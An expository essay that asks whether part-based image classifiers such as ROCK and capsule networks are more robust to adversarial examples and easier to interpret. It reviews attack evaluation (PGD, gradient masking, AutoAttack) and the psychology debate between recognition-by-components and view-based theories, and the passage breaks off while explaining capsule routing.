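# Do part-based representations make neural networks more robust and easier to understand?

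## The question and how it can be tested

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label such as "bird" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple numerical units joined by connections of varying strength. Training adjusts those strengths until the network correctly labels a large set of example pictures. Because training depends only on whether the labels are right, a network may label a picture "bird" because of the texture of feathers, a background of sky, or some regularity in the pixels that no person would notice.

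Some researchers have tried designing networks that first find the parts of an object and then identify the object from them. They hope that such networks will be harder to fool on purpose, cope better with new combinations of familiar things, and be easier for a person to inspect. A network can have one of these advantages without the others, so each needs its own kind of test.

A part-based representation is an internal code with separate, identifiable elements for an object's parts, which the network uses to classify the object. An ordinary classifier has no stage at which a person could point to a part such as a bird's head. *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces a simple part-based model called ROCK. Given a photograph of a bird, ROCK marks which pixels belong to the head, torso and wing.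 It then checks which of these regions touch, since a bird's head should join its torso, and picks the class whose expected connections it detects most strongly.

The parts of an object are easy to confuse with the objects in a scene or the properties of an object. A wing is part of a bird, but the bird and the fence it sits on are separate objects, and the bird's redness is a property with no region of its own. A network can represent one of these kinds of structure separately without doing the same for the others. It may store the bird and the fence in separate vectors without distinguishing the bird's parts, or code color apart from shape without having anything that represents a wing. Success at recombining colors and shapes is therefore weak evidence that a network represents body parts.

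Having parts also doesn't guarantee that a network can reuse them. A compositional representation has rules for combining reusable elements, so it can form new wholes from known parts. ROCK gives each class its own part labels, so the labels for a bird's head and a cat's head are unrelated. Its representation is part-based, but it offers no obvious way to describe an animal outside its set of classes.

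### The argument from human vision

The expectation that parts will bring robustness comes largely from a comparison with people. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. In an example from Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, a network that had correctly recognized an elephant confidently answers "clock" after a faint disturbance of the pixels, which a person might dismiss as a flaw in the image. Li and colleagues start from this contrast, and their argument comes to four steps:

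1. People recognize an object by its parts and their arrangement.
2. People resist adversarial examples.
3. People resist them because they recognize objects by parts.
4. A network that recognizes objects by parts will therefore resist them too.

Any of the four claims could be wrong. The claim that people recognize objects by their parts is based on recognition-by-components, a theory from the 1980s, and some vision scientists favor competing theories.

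People are not fully resistant to adversarial examples. Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two nearly identical copies of one photograph, each altered to push networks toward a different answer, and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. Even with unlimited time, viewers chose the same copy as the networks about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, with changes of 2 to 16 steps on the 255-step scale of pixel intensity. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) had earlier reported a similar bias when people saw the pictures only briefly. These effects are small, and in the two-copy experiments both copies showed the same object, so recognizing it did not help viewers choose.

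Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, report that small image changes designed with ordinary networks hardly affected human judgments, while small changes designed with networks already hardened against attack disrupted them massively. People typically needed about twice as large a change as the hardened networks did. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested people on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small, low-resolution pictures in ten classes. Three members of the research team tried to label the 2,629 attacked pictures, out of 10,000, that had fooled the team's best network. Average human accuracy comes to about 90% if people would label all the remaining pictures correctly. The team judged 727 of the pictures invalid because the alteration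 had erased the labeled object or turned it into a convincing picture of something else. By this estimate, even a perfect imitation of human vision would score well below 100% on this test, though the estimate relies on only three raters, all from the research team.

The opposing view rests on a stricter standard for adversarial examples. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) calls proper adversarial examples for people "exceedingly unlikely". A proper example would be a small change to any picture, such as one of bananas, that makes a person see any class chosen beforehand, such as a crocodile. The disagreement is partly about what counts as small. Both sides can accept that the changes that make an ordinary network fail barely affect a person, and the argument requires only this difference of degree.

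The weakest step is probably the claim that parts explain the resistance. People differ from networks in many other ways. For instance, they learn from a moving, three-dimensional world through several senses, while networks usually learn from still photographs. If resistance came with human-like vision in general, the most human-like networks should be the hardest to fool. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) tested this on 118 networks in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*. Average similarity to recordings from the primate visual cortex accounted for at most 13% of the variation in robustness. Similarity to human behavior accounted for about 7%, and only under the mildest attack. Resistance also doesn't guarantee human-like judgment. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated pictures on which pairs of attack-resistant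 networks disagreed and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each of the four networks matched individual people's choices 49% to 51% of the time on the pictures built to set it against another network, which is chance level. The majority choice of other people matched them about 86% of the time. Neither study manipulated parts, so neither refutes the argument, but they show that robustness and likeness to human vision don't always go together, so it is risky to infer one from the other.

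Even if all of that worked, the last step could still fail, because the part detectors are themselves pieces of a neural network. If tiny changes can make a bird detector miss a bird, they may also make a wing detector miss a wing.

### Measuring resistance to attack

Every robustness figure depends on how much the attacker may change the picture. Researchers usually limit the change to any pixel value to a maximum called epsilon. An epsilon of 8/255 lets each color value of each pixel rise or fall by at most 8 steps out of 255. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on unaltered pictures. Robust accuracy is the share that stay correct under attack, and it means little unless both the attack and epsilon are stated.

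The most common attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It uses the network's loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse, and the gradient of that loss, which shows for every pixel whether raising or lowering it would make the loss grow. Each step computes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\right)$$

where $x^t$ is the picture after $t$ steps, $y$ the correct label, $L$ the loss and $\alpha$ the step size. The projection $\Pi$ pulls back any pixel that has strayed beyond epsilon. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, also turned this attack into a defense. In adversarial training, the training procedure attacks the network's own examples at every step and teaches it to label the attacked versions correctly. In symbols, it looks for the network settings $\theta$ that minimize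 the average of $\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$, where $\delta$ ranges over all the changes that epsilon allows.

A network's measured robustness depends as much on what the attacker knows as on epsilon. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole network, including its connection strengths. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes adversarial examples on another network and tries them on the target. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 64% accuracy under transfer attacks and 46% under white-box ones. The gap is far wider for ROCK. On photographs in 125 classes, it kept 33.9% accuracy under a transferred PGD attack with epsilon at 8/255, but 10.7% under the strongest white-box attack that Li and colleagues devised, even with epsilon at only 1/255. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues note in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020)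 that the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so surviving one is weak evidence of robustness.

White-box attacks can also miss adversarial examples, which matters for part-based designs. PGD needs a useful gradient to find them. If a network contains a hard yes-or-no step, such as checking whether the head region touches the torso region, a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the answer unchanged, so the gradient through that step is zero or does not exist. PGD can then fail even though adversarial examples still exist, a problem called gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from one leading conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. One of their methods runs the network unchanged to get its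 answer but replaces the hard step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

They also list symptoms of masking that a reader can look for in a results table: a one-step attack beats a many-step one, an attack without access to the gradient beats a white-box attack, or an attacker with no limit on epsilon fails to bring accuracy to zero.

ROCK's check for matching joins is a hard step of this kind, so Li and colleagues wrote five attacks that work on the smooth parts of the system instead. Attacks designed with full knowledge of the defense they are meant to beat are called adaptive. How well they work depends on their designers' ingenuity. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defenses they studied, even though nearly all of the defenses' inventors had already run adaptive attacks.

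Researchers commonly measure robustness with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that Croce and Hein (2020) assembled in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, a third uses gradients differently, and the fourth needs no gradients. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models, and nearly all did worse than their papers had reported, 13 of them by more than 10 points. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, not a conclusive one. Hoak and colleagues had planned to include seven brain-inspired networks, whose front end simulates the primary visual cortex, in their study, but dropped them because AutoAttack could not run on the networks' altered or masked gradients. They suspect that earlier reports overstated these networks' robustness.

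A part-based network also needs to be compared with adversarially trained networks, because a modest white-box attack brings the accuracy of most undefended networks close to zero. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) tabulates how robust adversarially trained networks currently are and how much clean accuracy they lose. On ImageNet, the standard large collection of photographs, 30 defended models average 73.1% clean accuracy and 46.7% under AutoAttack with epsilon at 4/255. Their clean accuracy averages 8.5 points below that of undefended networks with the same or a closely related architecture. The stronger models do much better than the average. Swin-L, one of the four that Reznik and colleagues tested, reaches 79.7% clean and 62.3% under AutoAttack. To credit the parts with a gain, an experimenter has to compare two networks of similar size and training, one with parts and one without, under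 equally strong attacks. Even then, part labels give a network extra information about each training picture, and that information might help in some way unrelated to recognizing by parts.

### Five detectors and a vote

A small calculation, purely an illustration, shows why parts could help and what the help depends on. Suppose five detectors each look for a different part of a bird, and the network answers "bird" when at least three of them respond. Under some attack each detector fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. The vote fails when three or more detectors fail, which happens with probability

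$$10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5.$$

With $p = 0.3$ this comes to about 16%, roughly half the failure rate of a single detector. With $p = 0.7$ it comes to about 84%, so the vote fails more often than a single detector. If the detectors always fail together, the network fails as often as one detector would, 30% or 70% of the time.

An attacker who can alter every pixel can destroy the detectors' independence by following the gradient of the combined score to mislead all five at once. An attacker confined to a small patch of the picture may reach only one or two of them. Tramèr and colleagues tested a defense made of several networks, each of which had learned a different yes-or-no division of the classes. The defense chose the class that best fitted the networks' pattern of answers. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 57% at an epsilon of about 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues removed some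 numerical steps that had masked the gradient, then attacked all the networks jointly and brought accuracy below 5%. One of the five attacks on ROCK similarly targets all the parts at once, pushing every pixel toward the label "background" so that no part remains. At an epsilon of 1/255, it cut accuracy from 66.7% to 14.1%.

### New combinations

Systematic generalization means giving correct answers on new combinations of elements that were each present in training. To test for it, an experimenter holds some combinations out of training. For example, a network might be trained on red cubes, red spheres and blue spheres, then tested on blue cubes. Both blue and cubes appeared in training, so a failure must come from combining them. The useful measure is how far accuracy drops from new pictures of the training combinations to pictures of blue cubes, since the score on blue cubes means little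 alone. The test also gets harder as more combinations are held out. A network trained on 95 of 100 combinations can often handle the other five by relying on their similarity to those it was trained on, while a network trained on only 20 has a much harder task.

Writers on brain-inspired design sometimes also promise zero-shot learning, which means recognizing classes that were absent from training. *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2024), for example, surveys such designs under the headings of explainability, adversarial robustness and zero-shot learning. A new class may have features that the training data lacked, so zero-shot results cannot replace a test on held-out combinations, such as a familiar head on a familiar body when the two never appeared together in training.

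### Legibility

Legibility is how well a person can tell from a model's internal features what it is doing and what it will do next. One way to measure it is to have people predict the model's output. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to predict the labels that networks had given to strange pictures, some resembling television static, and found reliable agreement. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that the agreement was weak and came largely from educated guesses based on color and other surface features, made easier by the short list of possible answers. When they controlled for these factors, agreement fell to near chance.

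People in both experiments saw only the picture, so the results are a useful baseline. If a part-based network displays a map of the parts it has found, comparing the predictions of people who see the map with those of people who see only the picture shows how much the map contributes. The test set needs plenty of cases in which the network is wrong, because otherwise people will score well simply by naming the object.

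Good predictions don't establish that the displayed reason is the real one. A network could outline a bird's head neatly while its label depended on the sky behind it. Researchers can test this by deleting the head from the internal code to see whether the score for "bird" drops, then changing the sky to see whether the score stays the same. ROCK does well here by construction, since an explicit formula computes its label from the part regions, and anyone can work out how much a missing join would lower the score. But an ordinary segmentation network produces those regions, and its reasons for identifying a particular patch of pixels as a head are as obscure as those behind any other network's decision.

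## How people recognize objects: parts or stored views

People usually recognize an object even when it turns and casts a different image on the eye. Psychologists have two main explanations. According to structural description theories, people remember an object as a set of parts and the relations between them, which stay much the same as the object turns. According to view-based theories, they remember a set of images, or image features, each tied to a particular viewpoint. The argument for part-based networks starts from the claim that people recognize objects by their parts and how those parts are arranged, so it depends on the first explanation being at least roughly right.

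### Recognition by components

Marr and Nishihara proposed in 1978 that people store objects as three-dimensional parts related to one another in space. Marr and Nishihara offered no experiments to support this, as Peissig and Tarr point out in *Visual Object Recognition* (2007). Biederman's *Recognition-by-Components* (1987) provided some experimental support and proposed a much smaller set of parts.

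In his theory, the visual system first extracts the edges in an image, which gives something like a line drawing. It then cuts the drawing into regions at deep concavities, the inward notches that nearly always appear where two bulging shapes meet, such as where a cup's handle joins its side. At the same time, it registers whether the edges are straight, curve smoothly, run parallel, form a symmetrical figure, or end at a common point. These five properties identify the simple solid shape that each region depicts. Finally, it compares the arrangement of solids with arrangements in memory. A partial match can be enough, so a person can still recognize a chair that has lost a leg.

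Biederman chose those five properties because they survive most changes of viewpoint. A curved wire looks straight only from exactly the right direction, so a straight line in the image is good evidence of a straight edge in the world. Vision scientists call such properties nonaccidental. Metric properties, such as length, angle or degree of curvature, change continuously in the image as an object turns. People also judge them slowly and inaccurately. Deciding whether a line is 10, 12, 14, 16 or 18 centimeters long, for example, can take longer than recognizing a whole object.

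The solid shapes are called geons, short for "geometrical ions". Each one is the volume that a flat cross section sweeps out as it moves along an axis, and four choices define it:

- The edges of the cross section are straight or curved (2 options).
- The cross section is symmetrical under both reflection and quarter turns, under reflection only, or not at all (3 options).
- It keeps its size along the axis, expands, or expands and then contracts (3 options).
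- The axis is straight or curved (2 options).

Multiplying the number of options for each choice gives 36 geons. A square brick and a cylinder differ only in whether the cross section has straight or curved edges. A lemon shape has a round cross section that expands and then contracts along a straight axis.

The relations between geons matter as much as the geons. A curved handle on the side of a cylinder makes a cup, and the same handle across the top makes a pail. For a pair of geons, Biederman counted three relative sizes and three vertical positions (above, below or beside). He entered the positions as 2.4 options, because he judged that they apply to only about 80% of objects. He added two kinds of join, and a choice between the long and the short surface of each geon as the place where they meet. The number of possible two-geon objects is then

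$$36 \times 36 \times (3 \times 2.4 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2) \approx 74{,}649.$$

A third geon raises the total to about 154 million. He estimated generously that a person knows 30,000 distinguishable objects, counting ten typical shapes for each of 3,000 everyday categories. If those objects are spread fairly evenly over the possible combinations, two or three geons will usually be enough to tell one from all the others.

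The calculation shows that a code built from geons can represent 30,000 objects, but so can many other codes, so it doesn't show that the brain uses this one. It does show why the theory appeals to network designers, which is that the same small set of parts can describe every object. That is a more ambitious scheme than ROCK's, in which each part belongs to only one class.

Biederman also limited the theory to the first, fast categorization of an isolated object, such as recognizing it as a giraffe or a typewriter. He expected people to identify water, sand and snow mainly by color and texture, and he warned that faces might depend on special mechanisms.

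### Erasing the parts

The best-known evidence for the theory comes from drawings with missing lines. Biederman and Blickle erased part of the outline from line drawings of 35 common objects in two ways. In the recoverable versions, they erased the middles of lines, so a viewer could fill in each gap by extending the lines on either side. In the nonrecoverable versions, they erased the concavities where parts meet, and the remaining ends lined up across the gap. The curve of a cup's handle, for instance, ran smoothly into the curve of its rim, so the boundary between the two parts disappeared.

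People could hardly ever name the nonrecoverable drawings. The median error rate was 100%, and most viewers answered that they didn't know. More time didn't help, and even people who had named the intact drawings beforehand got more than 60% wrong with five seconds to look. People also got 65% of the recoverable drawings wrong when they saw them for a tenth of a second, but they named them with high accuracy when they had longer.

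The nonrecoverable drawings had also lost many of their corners, which might have explained why people couldn't recognize them. A second experiment, with 18 objects, tested this by erasing either the corners or the middles of lines, without creating any false continuations. When 65% of the outline was missing and people saw the drawing for a tenth of a second, the error rate was 54% with the corners erased and 31% with the middles erased. After three quarters of a second, errors fell below 10% in both conditions, so missing corners only slow recognition, whereas a false continuation across a notch prevents it.

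People can also recognize objects from only a few of their parts. In an experiment Biederman reports, 48 viewers saw drawings of objects that needed up to nine parts to look complete, such as an airplane. When the more complex objects had only three or four of their parts and appeared for a tenth of a second, viewers still named almost 90% of them correctly.

Equal amounts of missing line had very different effects, which is hard to reconcile with any theory in which people measure how much the whole picture overlaps with a stored one. The results are weaker evidence that the parts are geons. Biederman acknowledged that none of his experiments tested the specific set of 36 geons, or even whether the number of parts is limited. He also left open the possibility that people never recover solid shapes and instead recognize objects from properly arranged edge features, which a false continuation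 would also damage.

### The case for stored views

If people store parts that look the same from most angles, turning an object should hardly affect recognition until some of its parts disappear from view. Familiar objects are a poor test of this. Bülthoff, Edelman and Tarr (1994), in *How are three-dimensional objects represented in the brain?*, point out that a person may have stored dozens of views of a chair, so any new view would be close to a stored one and recognition would look independent of viewpoint. They and others therefore used objects that nobody had seen before, to control which views people learned.

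In a series of experiments by Tarr, people learned the names of objects made of cubes, each from one viewpoint, and then practiced at a few more viewpoints. At first they were slower and less accurate the further an object was turned from the view they had learned. With practice, the differences between the familiar viewpoints almost vanished. That could mean that people had worked out a description that holds from every angle, or that they had stored more views. To find out which, Tarr showed them the same objects from new viewpoints. Response times and errors rose again with the distance to the nearest familiar view, about as steeply as they had at the start. This suggests that people had stored more views, because a description that holds from every angle should have worked at the new viewpoints too.

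Bülthoff and Edelman tested how recognition depends on where a new view lies relative to learned ones, using objects that looked like bent wire. People saw each target from two viewpoints 75° apart, with the simulated camera rocking 15° to either side of each. They then judged whether each still picture showed the target or a similar object. Some test views lay between the two learned ones, some beyond them on the same circle around the object, and some off that circle, at right angles to it.

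| Direction of the circle with the learned views | Errors between the learned views | Errors beyond them | Errors off the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 9.4% | 17.8% | 26.9% |
| Vertical | 17.9% | 35.1% | 21.7% |

A simple model accounts for the advantage of views in between. Suppose that a person stores each learned view as a list of measurements $v_i$, such as the positions of corners in the image. A new image with measurements $x$ then gets the score

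$$f(x) = \sum_i w_i \, e^{-\lVert x - v_i \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2},$$

where the weights $w_i$ come from learning and $\sigma$ sets how quickly a stored view loses influence with distance. If the score passes a threshold, the model accepts the image as the target. An image between two stored views gets a contribution from both, while an image beyond them gets a useful contribution from only one. Bülthoff and colleagues call this view interpolation, and a simulation of it reproduced the human pattern in the horizontal experiment.

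Views off the circle were the hardest in the first experiment, but in the second they were easier than views beyond the learned ones. In both experiments, the harder views required generalizing over a vertical turn. The model can match these results if it weights vertical and horizontal changes differently, but view interpolation doesn't predict what those weights should be.

Recordings from monkeys fit the stored-view account fairly well. Peissig and Tarr describe work by Logothetis and Pauls, who trained monkeys to recognize wire and blob objects from a few angles and then recorded from 773 neurons in the temporal lobe. Of these, 71 responded to a particular object at a particular trained view, and only 8 responded to an object whatever its view. Repeated training on still pictures may have exaggerated this difference. When Booth and Rolls instead let monkeys play with new objects in their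 cages, 21 of the 153 neurons they recorded responded to objects regardless of view, and 75 others responded to specific views. The responses of those 21 were enough to tell the objects apart.

### Bent wires and charm bracelets

Biederman and Gerhardstein replied in 1993 that bent wires were a peculiar choice. All the wires consist of the same thin cylinders and differ only in their angles, which are metric properties. When they added one distinctive geon to each of ten such wires, rotating the objects barely slowed recognition. Response times rose by about one second for every 5,000° of rotation, or about 12 milliseconds for a 60° turn. They proposed that recognition should be independent of viewpoint when three conditions hold: the object divides into geons, its arrangement of geons differs from those of the other objects, and the same arrangement is visible from both viewpoints.

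Tarr and Bülthoff objected that the charms made the task too easy. A person who knows the target and has only a few alternatives can just look for the one feature that distinguishes it. Tarr and Vuong, in *Visual Object Recognition*, give the example of three objects colored red, green and blue. Color identifies each of them from every angle, but nobody would conclude that people generally recognize objects by color. Similarly, a cone-shaped charm might be enough to identify one bracelet among ten but be no help in identifying it among the thousands of objects that a person knows.

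Biederman and Bar (1999), in *One-shot viewpoint invariance in matching novel objects*, designed an experiment to address this objection. They made 12 new objects, each with two parts. For each object, they made one variant with a nonaccidental change to a part, such as a curved axis instead of a straight one, and another with a metric change, such as a longer part. They chose the variants so that people detected both kinds of change equally well when the object was not rotated. On each trial, a person saw one picture for 400 milliseconds, then a masking pattern, then a second picture in a different place on the screen, and answered "same" or "different". Participants had no training with the objects and didn't know what might change, so they had no giveaway feature to look for.

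Turning the objects by an average of 57° raised the rate of missed nonaccidental changes by 3.3 percentage points and the rate of missed metric changes by 46.2 points, to 59.5%, which is higher than the 50% that guessing would have produced. These figures come from ten people and the six objects for which the two kinds of change were equally easy to detect at both angles. A separate set of groups gave much the same result.

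A second experiment, with 40 people, mixed turned and unturned objects at random. Viewers still caught the nonaccidental changes about as well after a turn. But they missed most of the metric changes even when the object hadn't turned, so this experiment couldn't measure how much harder turning makes those changes to detect. Biederman and Bar suspected that not knowing whether the object would turn used up attention that metric comparisons need.

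Hayward and Tarr (1997), defending the view-based account in *Testing conditions for viewpoint invariance in object recognition*, ran two experiments that met all three conditions and still found that people became slower and less accurate as the angle grew. Biederman and Bar (2000), in *Differing views on views*, replied that these effects were small and arose because, at some angles, an edge that helps identify the object looks so short that viewers can barely tell whether it is straight or curved. This would slow people down whatever they had stored in memory. Biederman and Bar recommended testing with half turns of symmetrical objects, such as from one side view to the other, because a half turn brings the same parts back into view. A theory in which performance worsens as the angle grows predicts the worst performance at 180°, but performance often improves between 90° and 180°.

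Each side's complaint about the other's objects was reasonable. Bent wires lack the differences in part shape that distinguish most everyday objects, and charm bracelets add a difference that people can use without recognizing much. Tjan and Legge (1998), in *The viewpoint complexity of an object recognition task*, observed that researchers had no quantitative way to compare how much viewpoint matters for telling apart the objects in different sets. Without one, a large drop in performance when objects were turned could reflect either how people store objects or which objects the experimenter picked.

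Structural and view-based theorists also disagreed about what a theory of recognition should explain. According to Tarr and Vuong, structural theories concentrate on everyday categories ("that's a bear"), while view-based theorists also want to explain how people recognize species and individuals ("that's a grizzly", "that's Gentle Ben"). Bülthoff and colleagues accepted that errors often don't depend on viewpoint when people only have to name the category, and based their case on finer distinctions. Biederman (2001), in *Recognizing Depth-Rotated Objects*, argued that geons can explain these finer distinctions too, because even closely similar objects often differ in some nonaccidental property.

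### How the dispute faded

The two sides moved toward each other, and neither won outright. Structural theorists accepted that one object may need several descriptions, because their theory predicts recognition independent of viewpoint only while the same geons stay visible. A person can't infer the back of a house from its front, for example, and has to learn both. View-based theorists gave up part of their original account. Tarr and Pinker had suggested that people mentally rotate an unfamiliar view until it lines up with a stored one. Peissig and Tarr report that brain imaging later counted against this, because viewpoint affected different parts of the brain in mental rotation and in object recognition. Newer view-based models also relied on features that persist across changes of view, which Biederman and Bar said brought them closer to what the two had been advocating all along.

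Some later evidence is hard to fit into a pure version of either theory. *Object representations in ventral and dorsal visual streams*, a brain-imaging study, examined how the brain's response to an object weakens when the object appears again. It reports that this weakening was sensitive to the exact configuration of the picture, as a view-based theory would predict, but also occurred for split images, such as a horse cut into pieces and reassembled wrongly. Nobody has a stored view of such a horse, so some of the response must depend on pieces of the object.

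Hayward (2003), in *After the viewpoint debate*, describes how researchers had moved from asking whether people use structural or view information to asking how they combine the two. He cites a study by Foster and Gilson in which each kind of information contributed to performance and the contributions added up. Four years later, Peissig and Tarr, one of whom had been a leading advocate of stored views, went further and wrote that it was unclear whether the work on views even conflicts with structural theories. Experiments with rotated objects can show that the features in memory depend on viewpoint, but they don't show whether memory also records how those features relate to one another.

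The first step of the argument for part-based networks therefore holds only in a weak form. People are sensitive to parts and their arrangement, but there is no good evidence that they rely on these alone, or that the parts they use are the ones a designer would label, such as head, torso and wing.

### Shape and arrangement in people and networks

A related question is whether ordinary networks are already as sensitive to shape as people are. Biederman and Ju found that people identify simple line drawings about as well as color photographs. People identified the photographs 11 milliseconds faster but made 3.9% more errors. Color and texture seem to add little when the edges are clear.

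Networks can rely on texture where people rely on shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) tested both on pictures whose shape and texture disagree, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. In this cue-conflict test, among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used network trained on ImageNet photographs, chose it 22.1% of the time. The researchers then trained the same network on repainted photographs whose textures were unrelated to the class, and its share of shape answers rose to 81.4%. The network had no stage for finding parts in either case, so most of its original difference from people came from the training pictures.

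Scale also narrows the gap. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani et al., 2023) reported that a very large network answered by shape 87% of the time. A preference for texture depends on the network and its training data, and the strongest models can no longer be assumed to have it.

A network can prefer shape without representing how parts fit together. It could score well on the cue-conflict test by detecting short stretches of outline, such as an ear or a hoof, wherever they occur. Baker and Elder (2022) tested this with animal silhouettes in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*. They cut each silhouette in two, flipped one half from left to right and rejoined the halves, which disrupted the animal's overall configuration but kept almost all of the local outline. People got worse at naming the animals, while the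 networks' performance hardly changed. Altering the networks' training and design to make them more like the brain didn't produce the human pattern.

Newer models do better on a different test. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pairs of pictures made from the same pieces, arranged to depict objects from two different classes. A model gets credit only if it recognizes both objects, which it can't do from the pieces alone. Scores varied widely across 86 models. The best came from transformers trained either without labels or on pictures paired with text. In a transformer, distant regions of a picture can influence each other directly, and when the researchers blocked this influence, performance collapsed.

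Those high-scoring models have no separate, labeled element for a head or a wing, yet their answers depend on how the pieces of an object fit together. Even if people owe some advantage to their sensitivity to arrangement, a designer may be able to give a model that sensitivity through training and scale, without building in explicit parts. The anagram test doesn't measure resistance to attack, so it doesn't show whether these models are any harder to fool.

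### From turned objects to altered pixels

The viewpoint experiments provide little evidence about adversarial examples, because turning an object shifts its edges a long way across the image, while an attack with epsilon at 8/255 leaves the visible edges where they are and makes each pixel slightly lighter or darker. Nonaccidental properties by definition survive a change of viewpoint, but whether a system can still find them after an attack depends on how it extracts edges. Biederman did not model that stage, and he noted that no artificial system could yet extract edges as well as a person.

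He did explain why people cope so well with visual noise, such as leaves in front of a car. Noise hides a part only if it covers a notch in the outline and also breaks the lines on either side at exactly the points where they would join up falsely, which random noise almost never does. But this explanation depends on the noise being random, and an attacker chooses every change on purpose. In the nonrecoverable drawings, lines were deliberately erased at the notches, and most objects remained unrecognizable even after five seconds. When the same amount was erased from the middle of lines, viewers needed more time but could then name the objects with high accuracy. Erased lines are far larger changes than epsilon allows, so the drawings aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense. Still, they suggest that recognizing objects by parts protects much better against accidental damage than against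 damage aimed at the parts.

Experiments with adversarially altered pictures don't suggest that people recognize objects by their parts either. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues found that adversarial changes bias people who see a picture for less than a tenth of a second. As a control, they turned the same pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the picture. This did less harm, so the effect wasn't only due to reduced picture quality. Veerabadran and colleagues, who found the bias even with unlimited viewing time, attributed it to statistical regularities in natural images that both people and networks pick up. Zhou and Firestone's label-guessing experiments provide a different kind of evidence, because people can work out what a machine would answer without being fooled themselves.

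A view-based theory explains human resistance to small pixel changes as easily as a structural one. In the interpolation model, a picture gets a high score when its measurements are close to those of a stored view. If the measurements are the positions of corners, changing the brightness by a few steps barely moves them, so the score hardly changes. A person who stored only views could therefore be as hard to fool as one who stored only parts, as long as early vision gave both of them stable measurements. People's robustness is therefore not evidence that they recognize objects by parts, and it is no particular reason to expect a part-based network to be robust.

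## Capsule networks under distortion and attack

Human vision gives little reason to expect part-based networks to be robust, so the case for them depends on test results. Capsule networks are among the best-known attempts to make a classifier work out a whole from its parts. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) introduced the version that most later studies tested in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, and hoped it would cope with new viewpoints better than ordinary networks. Within about a year, they also reported that a related design resisted some adversarial attacks.

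### From parts to a whole

A unit in an ordinary network outputs a single number, which shows how strongly some feature is present. A capsule is a group of units that represents one part or object, and the units' outputs form a vector. The vector's length shows how likely it is that the part or object is present. Its direction shows the pose (position, size and orientation) and other properties, such as the thickness of a pen stroke.

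The main network of Sabour and colleagues classifies MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits in 28-by-28-pixel images. Ordinary feature detectors turn each image into 1,152 primary capsules, each a vector of eight numbers. These feed into ten digit capsules, one for each class, with sixteen numbers each. The primary capsules are meant to represent parts, and the digit capsules are meant to represent wholes. But training uses only the digit labels, so nothing forces a primary capsule to match a part that a person would recognize. Researchers later built a dataset, SynDaCaTE, to test whether capsules represent parts at all.

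Each primary capsule makes a prediction, or vote, about the pose of each digit. If $u_i$ is the output of part capsule $i$, its vote for digit $j$ is

$$\hat{u}_{j|i} = W_{ij}\,u_i,$$

where $W_{ij}$ is a matrix that the network learns in training. The matrix can capture a relation such as "the stem of a 9 is below its center". If someone writes the 9 at a tilt, the poses of the stem and the loop both change, and so do their votes, but the votes should still agree with each other. One matrix should therefore work for every angle. The idea resembles Biederman's stored relations between geons, except that capsules use exact metric quantities, which his theory avoided.

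The network then has to decide which whole each part belongs to. It does this by a procedure called routing by agreement. Each part divides its output among the digits in shares $c_{ij}$ that add up to 1, and each digit capsule computes

$$s_j = \sum_i c_{ij}\,\hat{u}_{j|i}, \qquad v_j = \frac{\lVert s_j\rVert^2}{1+\lVert s_j\rVert^2}\,\frac{s_j}{\lVert s_j\rVert}.$$

The second formula, the squashing function, keeps the vector's direction and brings its length below 1, so that the length can serve as a probability. A vector of length 2 shrinks to 0.8, and one of length 0.1 shrinks to about 0.01.

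The network computes the shares from scores $b_{ij}$, which start at zero, using $c_{ij} = e^{b_{ij}} / \sum_k e^{b_{ik}}$. After each round, it adds the product $v_j \cdot \hat{u}_{j|i}$ to $b_{ij}$. This product is large when a part's vote points the same way as the digit's combined vector, so each part sends more of its output to digits for which its vote is similar to those of other parts.

In a made-up example, a network detects a loop above a stem and must decide whether they form a 9 or a 6. Both parts vote $(2, 0)$ for the position of the 9, so they agree completely. For the 6, the loop votes $(0, 2)$ and the stem votes $(2, 0)$. They disagree because no single 6 could have its parts in these places.

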